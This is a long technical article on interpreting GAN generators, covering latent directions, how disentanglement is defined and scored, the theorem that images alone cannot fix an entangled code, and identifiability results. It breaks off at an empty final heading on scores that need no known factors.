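# Interpreting GAN generators: latent directions, disentanglement and the control of generated samples

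## How a GAN generates data, and what interpreting it should provide

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new data resembling the examples in its training set. For instance, a GAN trained on photographs of faces produces images of people who do not exist. It consists of two neural networks that train against each other: a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a sample, and a discriminator, which estimates how likely a sample is to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method.

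The random numbers fed into a GAN generator have no meaning of their own, so a user who wants the same face in a different pose has no obvious number to change. Interpreting the generator means finding, or building in, a link between those numbers and properties a person can name, such as pose, age or the width of a pen stroke. Researchers call these properties factors of variation.

### Two networks and one objective

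The list of numbers is the latent code, usually written z, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) describes a generator simple enough to follow step by step. Its code is 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. One layer uses learned weights to compute 200 weighted sums of these numbers and replaces any negative sum with zero. The next layer combines the 200 results with other numbers computed from a label naming a digit, and outputs 1,200 numbers. The last layer turns these into 784 numbers between 0 and 1, which are the brightness values of a 28-by-28 grey picture of a handwritten digit. If the label and weights are fixed, the same code always gives the same picture, and a new code gives a different one.

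Training sets the weights. The discriminator D takes a picture x and outputs a single number, the probability that x came from the training data. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = \underset{\text{real pictures } x}{\text{average}} \big[\log D(x)\big] \; + \; \underset{\text{random codes } z}{\text{average}} \big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

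The first term averages over real pictures and is high when D gives them high probabilities. The second averages over random codes and is high when D gives generated pictures low probabilities. Training updates D to raise V and G to lower it. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one update of D with one of G. They also recommended training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising the second term, because early in training D rejects generated pictures with near certainty, so the second term goes flat and G receives almost no signal about how to improve.

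They also derived the optimum of this game. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_g is the distribution of generated pictures. With that discriminator, V reaches its minimum of −log 4 exactly when p_g equals p_data, and D then outputs one half for every picture. This result assumes networks with unlimited capacity. Real training can fall well short of the optimum, for example in mode collapse, where the generator maps many different codes to a few samples.

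### Why the code can be tangled

The condition for winning mentions only the distribution of pictures. Nothing in it concerns which code produced which picture.

Suppose the data are pen strokes that differ in tilt and width, and a code is two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Generator A draws a stroke with a tilt of 10·z₁ degrees and a width of 2 + 0.5·z₂ pixels. Each coordinate changes one factor, so the code is called disentangled. Generator B rotates the code by 45 degrees before applying A. Moving z₁ from 0 to 1 in generator B tilts the stroke by about 7 degrees and also widens it by about 0.35 pixels, so its coordinates are entangled. Rotating the code doesn't change its distribution, so A and B produce the same strokes with the same frequencies, and V is the same for both, whatever the discriminator. Any disentanglement in a trained generator's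 code therefore has to come from something besides the objective, such as the network's architecture.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *InfoGAN* that the GAN formulation puts no restrictions on how the generator uses its noise, and that it is easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations. They illustrated this with latent traversals, which are rows of samples in which one coordinate of the code changes while everything else stays fixed. They printed several rows in a grid, each starting from a different random code. In an ordinary GAN for handwritten digits, varying the coordinate produced changes with no clear meaning.

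A coordinate should have the same effect in every row. One that thickens the stroke in one row and bends it in the next does not control stroke width. Even a consistent traversal is weak evidence by itself, because someone chose which coordinates and starting codes to print, and five rows do not show what happens at thousands of other codes.

### Naming, controlling and explaining

Researchers use "interpretable" to cover at least three aims. One is to identify which properties vary across the samples and where in the latent space or the network they lie. Another is to control the samples, changing one property while the rest stay the same. Some researchers want to explain, layer by layer, how the network produces a property. A method can achieve any one of these aims and fail at the others.

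Locating a property in a GAN's latent space doesn't always make it possible to control that property, and this happens often enough that at least one method tests for it. Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, describes a procedure that generates thousands of images and scores each with ready-made attribute classifiers (networks that detect a property such as glasses or indoor lighting). For each property, it fits a boundary in the latent space between codes with the property and codes without it, which gives about a hundred candidate boundaries. The procedure then moves codes across each boundary, generates the images again, and ranks the boundaries by how much the classifier's score rises.

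Some methods search a trained generator without labels and return a list of latent directions, vectors that a user can add to a latent code to change the sample. The directions come without names, and Zhou lists annotating them as an open problem, along with judging whether the search worked. A user may find a direction that reliably changes samples but have to look at the images to work out what it changes.

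Neither of these explains the mechanism, because adding a vector to the input and watching the output leaves everything in between unexamined. GAN Dissection, which Zhou also describes, compares the activity of individual filters in the generator with the regions of the output picture that show, for example, trees. It then turns the matching filters up or down to add or remove trees. This combines naming with control at the level of the network's parts. The explanation is still only partial, since knowing which filters draw trees does not explain how the code determines where a tree goes.

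Explanations also need to be tested. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, call an interpretation method trustworthy if it properly reveals the model's underlying rationale, whether or not the result pleases a human reader. They cite a check in which researchers randomised part of a network's weights and reran several explanation methods. A few of the methods returned the same explanation as before, so their explanations could hardly have depended on what the network had learned. Those methods were explaining image classifiers, but explanations of a generator could fail in the same way.

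The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 63 studies, distinguishes transparency (openness about a system's architecture, data and processes), interpretability (how easily a person can understand its internal logic) and explainability (giving understandable reasons for a particular output). It found no standard way to evaluate any of the three for generative models.

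### Controls with labels and without them

The most direct way to make a generator controllable is to build the control in during training. Mirza and Osindero fed a label y to both networks, so that the generator computes G(z|y) and the discriminator D(x|y). The discriminator can then reject even a perfect 7 if its label is 3, which forces the generator to match the label. Their conditional GAN produced rows of digits with one digit type per row. They presented it as a proof of concept, and it scored lower than the ordinary GAN of Goodfellow and colleagues (132 against 225) on an estimate of how probable the model makes unseen test digits.

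With labels, the control has a known meaning from the start, but someone has to label the data, and the control covers only what the labels cover. Unlabelled properties such as slant and stroke width still depend on z, and the objective still allows them to be entangled there.

The alternative is to do without labels, either by encouraging the generator during training to give some of its inputs a recognisable effect, as InfoGAN does, or by searching a generator after ordinary training. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes the conditional variable in this case as "no longer given but to be discovered through training". This avoids labelling, which Zhou notes is very time-consuming for people who train generators on cats or anime, but nobody knows in advance which property a control will change. A third approach trains the generator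 without labels or attribute classifiers, then uses them to find directions in it.

Some work on finding controls without labels uses variational autoencoders (VAEs) instead of GANs. A VAE consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code, trained together with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. The decoder does the job of a GAN's generator, and the encoder can produce a code for any real image, which a plain GAN cannot do.

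### Scoring the images

None of this is much use if the images are poor, and the usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They passed real images, and 50,000 generated ones, through Inception-v3, a network for classifying photographs, and recorded the activity of its last pooling layer. They then computed the mean m and covariance C of that activity for the generated set, the same quantities m_w and C_w for the real set, and the distance between the two:

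$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets match in mean and covariance. When Heusel and colleagues damaged face images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, or mixed in photographs of other things, FID rose steadily as the damage increased. The older Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, improved.

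FID is computed from images alone, without the codes that produced them. Generators A and B from the toy example would therefore get the same FID, and a low value is no evidence that a generator has usable controls. A low FID can also be misleading about image quality. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found clear visible distortions in two fast generators that had low FIDs. Values also depend on the dataset and the sampling settings, so an FID of 3 on faces is not comparable to an FID of 3 on general photographs.

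### Where GANs stand in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion and flow models now lead image generation, as Beißwenger, Dihlmann and Lensch (2026) note in *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images*. These models start from pure noise and refine it into an image over many steps, whereas GANs, which used to lead, need one pass through the generator.

GANs have kept improving. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the method's reputation for instability comes from the objective. Their version scores each generated image relative to a real one and penalises steep gradients in the discriminator on both. On a test set with 1,000 distinct types of image, a generator trained with this objective covered all 1,000, against 693 with the classic objective and the same penalties. They then took StyleGAN2, from the family of generators on which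 researchers have built many of the best-known controls, removed its special features and modernised the rest. The resulting model, R3GAN, improved on StyleGAN2's FID on face photographs, from 3.78 to 2.75. But the removed features included those that make StyleGAN easy to control, and Huang and colleagues state that R3GAN is not suitable for direct use in image editing or controllable generation.

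GAT, a GAN from *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025), reached an FID of 2.18 in one pass on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That was the best one-pass result in the paper's comparison, though multi-step models did better. W-Flow, from *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), has since surpassed it. Its training moves the generated distribution towards the real one along a mathematically defined path.

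| Model | Kind | Passes per image | FID, ImageNet at 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | flow | 1 | 3.43 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.30 |
| GAT-XL/2 | GAN | 1 | 2.18 |
| LightningDiT-XL/2 | diffusion/flow | 250 × 2 | 1.35 |
| W-Flow, XL size | gradient flow | 1 | 1.29 |

(StyleGAN-XL's figure flatters it, because its discriminator uses a network that had already trained on ImageNet, and this lowers FID by more than the images improve.)

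Adversarial training has spread to the models that displaced GANs. Many leading few-step generators rely on it for final refinement, according to *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025). In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained an existing flow model with a discriminator and cut its ImageNet FID without guidance (a common sampling aid that strengthens the effect of the label) from 8.26 to 3.63. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used a single adversarial loss to turn text-to-image diffusion models into one-step generators that beat their multi-step originals on FID.

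Discriminators also help to train image decoders, the networks that turn a diffusion model's compressed output into pixels. Beißwenger and colleagues explain that compression loses information, so the safest output under a pixel-by-pixel loss is a blurry average of the possible images. A discriminator penalises this blur. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) trains its decoder with a discriminator loss and two measures of reconstruction error.

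Most of these systems keep the GAN's discriminator but often not its short latent code. GAT starts from a vector of about 64 numbers, which Hyun and colleagues describe as semantically meaningful and useful for manipulating images. ROAD's generator takes its architecture from a diffusion model, so its noise input is about as large as the compressed image. Methods for finding directions in a compact code therefore apply naturally to GAT but much less obviously to ROAD.

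Complete GANs, including the short input code, are still used where data are scarce, particularly in medicine, where researchers generate synthetic images to enlarge the training sets of diagnostic classifiers. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) calls them the most thoroughly characterised family of models for medical image synthesis. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) uses StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 with an established recipe for training on limited data, partly because twelve separate generators fit within a single-GPU compute budget. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) adapts R3GAN to images of embryos.

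A GAN trained on a small dataset may overfit, so that it can only reproduce its training samples. De Mitri and colleagues list this among the main risks. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), some GAN samples lay directly on top of real training images, while others formed a separate cluster of blurred averages. A traversal through such a generator would probably jump between memorized images, with little smooth variation for a control to act on.

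## What "disentangled" means, how it is scored, and why data alone cannot fix it

The formulas for stroke generators A and B show that B mixes tilt with width. Nobody has such a formula for a trained generator, so a claim that its code is disentangled needs a definition and a way to measure it. Several definitions and measures exist, and they give different results for some codes. A and B also produce identical images, so no amount of training images can show which of them has the right code.

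### Definitions, and codes that separate them

Most researchers share the intuition that changing one underlying factor should change one thing in the code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) noted in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition of disentanglement was widely accepted.

The weakest definition requires only that the coordinates be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, called this a starting point that many researchers accept, but conceded that no strong evidence linked independence to disentanglement. The definition is nearly useless for GANs because a GAN's input is usually a list of independent random numbers. Generator B therefore meets it, as does almost every GAN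 before training starts.

A stricter definition requires one coordinate per factor. Each coordinate must respond to a single factor, and each factor must occupy a single coordinate. A code can meet one requirement without the other. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an object that can turn through a full circle. The true factor is one angle, but the code stores its sine and cosine. Both coordinates respond only to rotation, so the code meets the first requirement, but it fails the second because it uses two coordinates for one factor.

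Another definition of disentanglement requires one linear subspace per factor, meaning a line or plane in the latent space along which only that factor changes. Generator B meets this definition because tilt changes along one diagonal of its latent space and width along the other. A user who knows the two diagonals can therefore control each factor without changing the other. This definition is the relevant one for latent directions, which don't have to line up with the coordinate axes.

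A generator may also have no single latent direction that changes only tilt. Suppose generator C rotates each code by an angle that grows with the code's distance from the origin (57 degrees at distance 1, 115 degrees at distance 2) and then applies A. A normal distribution looks the same in every direction at a given distance, so the rotation doesn't change the distribution of codes, and C draws the same strokes as A with the same frequencies. But the direction that changes only tilt is now different at every code.

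| Code | Independent coordinates | One coordinate per factor | One linear subspace per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A: tilt, width | yes | yes | yes |
| Generator B: A's code rotated by 45° | yes | no | yes |
| Generator C: A's code twisted | yes | no | no |
| Sine and cosine of an angle, plus size | no | no | yes |

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of coordinates. Its example is a grid world with one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and can change colour by stepping around a circle of hues. An object that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. These moves can be combined and undone, and mathematicians call such a set of moves a group. This group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes, and each kind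 changes one property and leaves the other two unchanged. A code is disentangled with respect to this split if it divides into subspaces, one for each kind of move, and each kind affects only its own subspace.

They also proposed a linear version, in which every move must act on its subspace as a matrix. In the notation of *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020), the group is a product G₁ × … × G_K and the code space divides into matching subspaces Z₁, …, Z_K. If h(x) is the code of an image x, then applying the moves g = (g₁, …, g_K) to the image must satisfy

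$$h(g \cdot x) = \big(\rho_1(g_1), \ldots, \rho_K(g_K)\big)\, h(x)$$

where the matrix ρ_k(g_k) acts only on Z_k.

Under the linear symmetry-based definition, a code that represents hue by its cosine and sine can be disentangled, but one that represents it by a single angle cannot. The one-coordinate definition gives the opposite result. Enough steps around the colour circle lead back to the starting hue, and the linear definition requires each step to act on the code as a linear map. On a single number, a linear map is multiplication by a constant, and only 1 and −1 can return a nonzero number to its starting value when applied repeatedly, so a single hue coordinate fails. On the cosine and sine, each step acts as a rotation matrix, which is linear.

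Some factors cannot be separated, and rotations in three dimensions are an example. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. The group of 3D rotations therefore doesn't split into three separate parts, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that a code should keep all 3D rotations in one subspace. This definition rules out treating pitch, yaw and roll as three factors with separate controls.

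This definition depends on how someone chooses to divide the group of transformations, and a group may also divide into parts that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could find the natural division by acting in the world and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. A GAN trains on unordered still images, with no record of which transformation links one to another.

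Fragemann and colleagues also describe a definition that suits a generator better, because it concerns only how the code affects the output. *Consistency* means that a factor stays fixed as long as its coordinate does, however the other coordinates change. *Restrictiveness* means that changing the coordinate changes no other factor. A user who wants to edit a face without changing the person needs restrictiveness.

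### Scoring a code against known factors

The standard scores compare a code c₁, …, c_D with the known values of factors v₁, …, v_K. These values usually come from synthetic image sets such as dSprites, which contains simple shapes in 40 orientations, 6 sizes and 32 positions along each axis.

Two of the scores are computed by holding one factor fixed. For the β-VAE score (named after the model it was first used to evaluate, a VAE with a heavier penalty on its codes), the evaluator draws pairs of images that share the value of one factor and differ at random in the others. The absolute differences between the paired codes are averaged over many pairs, and a linear classifier predicts the shared factor from these averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy. For the FactorVAE score, the evaluator fixes one factor across a batch, finds the code coordinate that varies least, and predicts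 the factor from that coordinate by majority vote.

Both scores can give full marks to a code whose coordinates each mix several factors. For example, rotating two independent standard normal factors by 30 degrees gives c₁ = 0.87v₁ − 0.5v₂ and c₂ = 0.5v₁ + 0.87v₂. When v₁ is fixed, c₁ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and c₂ of 0.87. When v₂ is fixed, these values swap. The coordinate that varies least always identifies the fixed factor, which is enough for full marks on both scores. Chen, Li and colleagues criticised the β-VAE score for missing misaligned axes and credited the FactorVAE score with detecting them, but it doesn't detect this rotation.

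Their own proposal was the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information I(c; v) measures how much knowing c reduces uncertainty about v, and the entropy H(v) is the uncertainty there was to begin with. For each factor, MIG takes the coordinate with the most information, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the entropy:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(c_{j^{(k)}}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j^{(k)}} I(c_j; v_k)\Big)$$

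Here j^(k) is the most informative coordinate for factor k. The gap is small if two coordinates share a factor, which happens when the axes are rotated or when the code stores the same thing twice. The sine-and-cosine code therefore scores poorly. With 40 evenly spaced orientations, sine and cosine carry equal information about the angle, so the gap for orientation is 0. If a third coordinate stores size exactly, the gap for size is 1, and the code's MIG is 0.5 even though no coordinate mixes factors.

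Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, preferred three numbers to one. Their method, DCI, trains a model to predict each factor from the code and reads off a matrix R, where R_ij is the importance of coordinate i in predicting factor j. Dividing a row by its sum gives shares P_ij, which show how coordinate i divides its usefulness among the factors. The disentanglement of that coordinate is

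$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

The sum is the negative of the entropy of the shares. With the logarithm in base K, D_i is 1 for a coordinate that helps predict only one factor and 0 for one that helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average that weights each coordinate by how much it matters, so irrelevant coordinates hardly count. Completeness applies the same formula down the columns. It is 1 if a single coordinate predicts the factor and 0 if all D coordinates contribute equally. Informativeness depends on the prediction error.

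Now a toy case with two factors and two coordinates. The importances of c₁ split 90/10 between the factors, and those of c₂ split 10/90. For c₁,

$$D_1 = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 1 - 0.137 - 0.332 \approx 0.53$$

and c₂ gets the same, so the code scores 0.53. If both coordinates split 50/50, the entropy is 1 and the score is 0. The scale is harsh near the top, since even a 99/1 split gets only 0.92. The 30-degree rotation, with the regression weights 0.87 and 0.5 as importances, splits about 63/37 and scores 0.05. A code with full marks on the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores is therefore close to worthless by DCI. The sine-and-cosine code gets a disentanglement of 1 and a completeness of about 0.68.

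DCI scores also depend on the model used to predict the factors. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot, varying the two viewing angles and the three colour channels, and compared four ways of obtaining a ten-number code. They predicted the factors from each code with a sparse linear regression (lasso) and with a random forest, which can capture nonlinear relationships.

| Code | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest |
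|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

InfoGAN, the only GAN in the comparison, scores best on all four measures. But switching the predictor raises every code's disentanglement score by more than 0.15 and shrinks InfoGAN's lead over β-VAE from 0.09 to 0.01, so DCI values from papers that used different predictors are not comparable. Even InfoGAN used three coordinates for the horizontal viewing angle, a circular factor.

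Locatello and colleagues compared the scores across thousands of trained models and found only partial agreement. All the scores except modularity correlated with each other, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants and mildly on four other datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores tended to agree, as did MIG and DCI, which fits the 30-degree example. When a paper reports only one score, it therefore matters which pair that score belongs to.

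### What the scores need, and what a plain GAN lacks

These scores require known factors and a way to get a code from an image, which a plain GAN lacks. The teapot comparison could include InfoGAN only because its training adds a network that estimates the code from the image.

For other GANs, an evaluator can work in the opposite direction by drawing a code, generating an image from it and labeling the image with attribute classifiers. The DCI scores for StyleGAN reported in a later section come from this procedure. Classifier errors affect these scores, which cover only properties that have a classifier.

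Researchers still use DCI and have extended it. *DCI-ES* (2022) adds measures of a code's size and its explicitness (roughly, how simple a predictor can be and still extract the factors). *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies this version to interpretability methods, using probes (small predictors) to find how many known concepts each learned feature captures.

Eastwood and Williams identified a case in which their disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid. If the factors are distributed the same way in every direction, as independent standard normals are, and the images depend linearly on them, then the images determine the factors only up to a rotation. The scores would then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

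### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved a general form of this difficulty that doesn't depend on normal distributions or linearity. Their theorem assumes at least two statistically independent factors, v₁ to v_d, and allows any process for turning them into images. The learning method receives only the images, without labels, pairs of related images, or any order in time.

Under these premises, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(v) has exactly the same distribution as v but is completely entangled with it. Each output of such a map depends on every factor almost everywhere.

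Generator B's 45-degree rotation, applied to two standard normals, is the simplest instance:

$$\hat v_1 = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat v_2 = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new pair is again two independent standard normals, but each now mixes both factors.

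Two processes can generate images with the same distribution. The first draws v and turns it into an image. The second draws v̂, rotates it back to v, and then makes the image in the same way. If a method recovers v perfectly from the first process's images, it returns the same code for the second's, because it receives the same data. But the second process's true factors are v̂, which that code mixes completely. The method therefore has to fail for at least one process, and more images don't help.

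The theorem covers every training method that uses only images, including GANs, and it also covers factors that are not normally distributed. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rotating them directly would push some values outside that range, but one can convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. This map leaves the pair (0.5, 0.5) fixed and sends (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82). This change in one factor therefore changes both coordinates equally, although the coordinates are still independent and evenly spread.

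Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that unsupervised disentanglement can work in practice. Real images come from processes with some structure, and a method could exploit that structure if its built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, match it. They stressed that the method must prefer certain solutions and that the data must be such that those solutions are the true ones. The theorem as proved covers only independent factors, though they expected it to extend to dependent ones.

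### Over 12,000 trained models

To test how well the available biases worked, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs. They compared six penalties meant to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths, with 50 random seeds and on seven datasets. Every model had the same architecture and a ten-dimensional code.

The choice of penalty alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the penalty and its strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets the starting weights. A run with a good seed and a bad setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

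Seeds would matter less if one could recognise the good runs. The team found no clear link between disentanglement and signs that need no labels, such as reconstruction error. A setting chosen with labels on one dataset and then used on another did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials if the score stayed the same, and in 54.9% if the score changed too. When only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7%.

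They also questioned whether a disentangled code lets a classifier learn from fewer examples, as it should. To test this, they divided accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. They noted that this is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because few of their models were reliably disentangled.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven scores, and reached the same conclusions. They added that the scores differ because they define disentanglement differently and estimate the relation between codes and factors differently.

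All of these models were VAEs. The theorem also applies to GANs, but the percentages do not, and the study does not estimate how much a GAN's disentanglement varies from seed to seed. Still, a single GAN with a beautiful latent traversal is weak evidence for the method that produced it, because the study shows how much chance can affect disentanglement in a closely related setting.

### Architecture and hints

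If VAEs disentangle at all, something in them must be breaking the tie between A and B. The usual explanation was the penalty that pushes their coordinates towards independence. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) argues that this cannot be the full explanation, because normalizing flows (models that learn an invertible map between images and codes) train under the same pressure and usually come out entangled.

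They point to the VAE's encoder, which maps each image to a small cloud of possible codes and sets the cloud's spread separately for each coordinate, so the cloud cannot tilt. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this constraint pushes the decoder towards a form in which each coordinate changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by the others.

To test this, Simon and colleagues trained a β-VAE and an otherwise identical model whose clouds could take any shape. Each figure is a mean over ten seeds.

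| Dataset and score | β-VAE | Same model, flexible clouds |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3DShapes, DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 3DShapes, MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3DShapes, β-VAE score | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The more flexible model should match the independence target better, yet it disentangles worse. Much of the disentanglement therefore seems to come from a modelling choice that many people had treated as a convenience. The β-VAE score is lenient and still gives 0.80 to a model with a DCI of 0.18. Results also vary widely across seeds, since the 0.53 has a standard deviation of 0.30.

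A GAN has no such clouds, so it gets no help of this kind, though some GAN methods penalise overlapping effects directly.

The other way to break the tie is to supply a little more than images. Suppose someone provides pairs of strokes that have the same width and different tilts, without labelling either property or saying which one is shared. The two strokes in each pair differ in one coordinate of A's code but in both coordinates of B's. A method that prefers codes in which few coordinates change within a pair would therefore choose A. Locatello and colleagues recommended this kind of weak supervision, along with video (where neighbouring frames share most of their factors) and interaction with an environment.

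### When images alone are enough

A set of models is identifiable if the data determine the factors up to their order and individual scales. The theorem shows that this is impossible when any data-generating process is allowed, so identifiability results restrict the process and then prove that only one solution remains, up to order and scale.

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) assumes *local isometry*, which means that JᵀJ = I at every point, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the factors. A small step in the factors then changes the image by the same amount, and different factors change it in perpendicular directions. Moving a white square around a black background meets this condition. The paper also assumes that the factors are sufficiently far from normally distributed.

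Their method applies two older algorithms in turn. Hessian eigenmaps takes each image's nearest neighbours, finds the main directions of variation within each neighbourhood, and combines these local maps into a global one. Under local isometry, this recovers the factors up to a linear mixture. Independent component analysis (ICA) then undoes the mixture. A mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to normally distributed than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the directions that are least normal. If the variables are themselves normal, every direction is equally normal and ICA cannot separate them.

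To test this on realistic pictures, Horan and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to make eight sets of 3,000 images. Each set varied a pair of latent directions that an earlier method had found, such as a cat's pose and fur colour, by independent, evenly spread amounts. On the cat images, the factors their method recovered had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders (networks that compress images and rebuild them) they tested. Their method succeeded on all eight sets, in seconds, while the autoencoders did no better than simple principal components.

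Each set varied only two factors, which 3,000 images cover densely. The proof assumes unlimited data, and Horan and colleagues warn that sparser samples can mislead this family of algorithms. The factors were also StyleGAN2's own directions, so the test shows that one can recover a generator's directions from its images, but gives no evidence that real photographs meet the conditions. GANs also usually take an input that is normal in every coordinate, which is the case ICA cannot handle. Local isometry does not solve this problem, because a locally isometric generator remains locally isometric when its input is rotated.

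Simon and colleagues drop the requirement that step sizes be equal and keep only the requirement that effects be perpendicular. They also drop statistical independence, because distinct properties such as hair length and gender often go together in data. Instead, they require that every combination of factor values be possible, even if some are rare.

They illustrate this with a ball on a field. Its position can be recorded as distances along the two sides, or as a distance and an angle from some point. In both systems, changing one coordinate moves the ball perpendicular to the direction the other moves it, so that condition alone can't distinguish them. But if the field is rectangular, every combination of the two side distances lies inside it, while some combinations of distance and angle lie outside, so the side distances are preferred. On a round field, distance and angle from the centre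 would be preferred instead (setting aside the centre itself, where the angle is undefined). The shape of the data therefore determines which factors count as real.

The proof requires the factors to have a limited range and the model to meet some smoothness conditions. In simulations, the team trained 720 flows on data with three, six or nine known factors. Flows with a penalty for overlapping effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were dependent, while flows without the penalty failed to recover them even though they fitted the data equally well.

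Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the impossibility claims, but it is consistent with the theorem, which concerns unrestricted processes. The dispute is over whether the properties people care about satisfy the assumptions. Ageing turns hair grey, so in photographs of faces, age and hair colour change some of the same pixels in the same way, and their effects are not perpendicular. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of separate factors, which would make age and hair colour, in the ordinary sense, the wrong factors. The other condition also fails for any training set that lacks some combinations entirely, a problem discussed later under correlated attributes.

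*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) restricts the process differently, defining factors by how they act on the image rather than by how often their values occur. Its strictest condition is that no two factors affect the same pixel. A looser one lets the affected regions overlap, as with shadows or partly hidden objects, provided that neither region contains the other. Under such conditions, plus technical ones, Matthes and colleagues prove that one can recover the factors up to their order and an invertible relabelling within each, even if a factor needs several numbers. Both conditions look hard to meet for portraits, because turning a head changes nearly every pixel of the face, including all those that glasses occupy. The paper also offers criteria based on sparsity and on how factors interact, which do not depend on separate regions.

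*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) also looks for structure in the derivatives. It notes that more explicit restrictions on the process suit particular applications, such as separating audio sources, but that most generative modelling problems lack such structure.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, applied the idea to current image generators, though to diffusion models rather than GANs. They assume that concepts form a sparse hierarchy, in which each high-level concept, such as a bicycle, depends on a few lower-level ones, and prove that under this and some other conditions a model can recover each concept separately. They then imposed sparsity on the internal representations of text-to-image models and extracted graphs of concepts. In their experiments they could steer the output with these graphs, but that doesn't show that the generators meet the conditions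 of the proof.

### Scores that need no known factors

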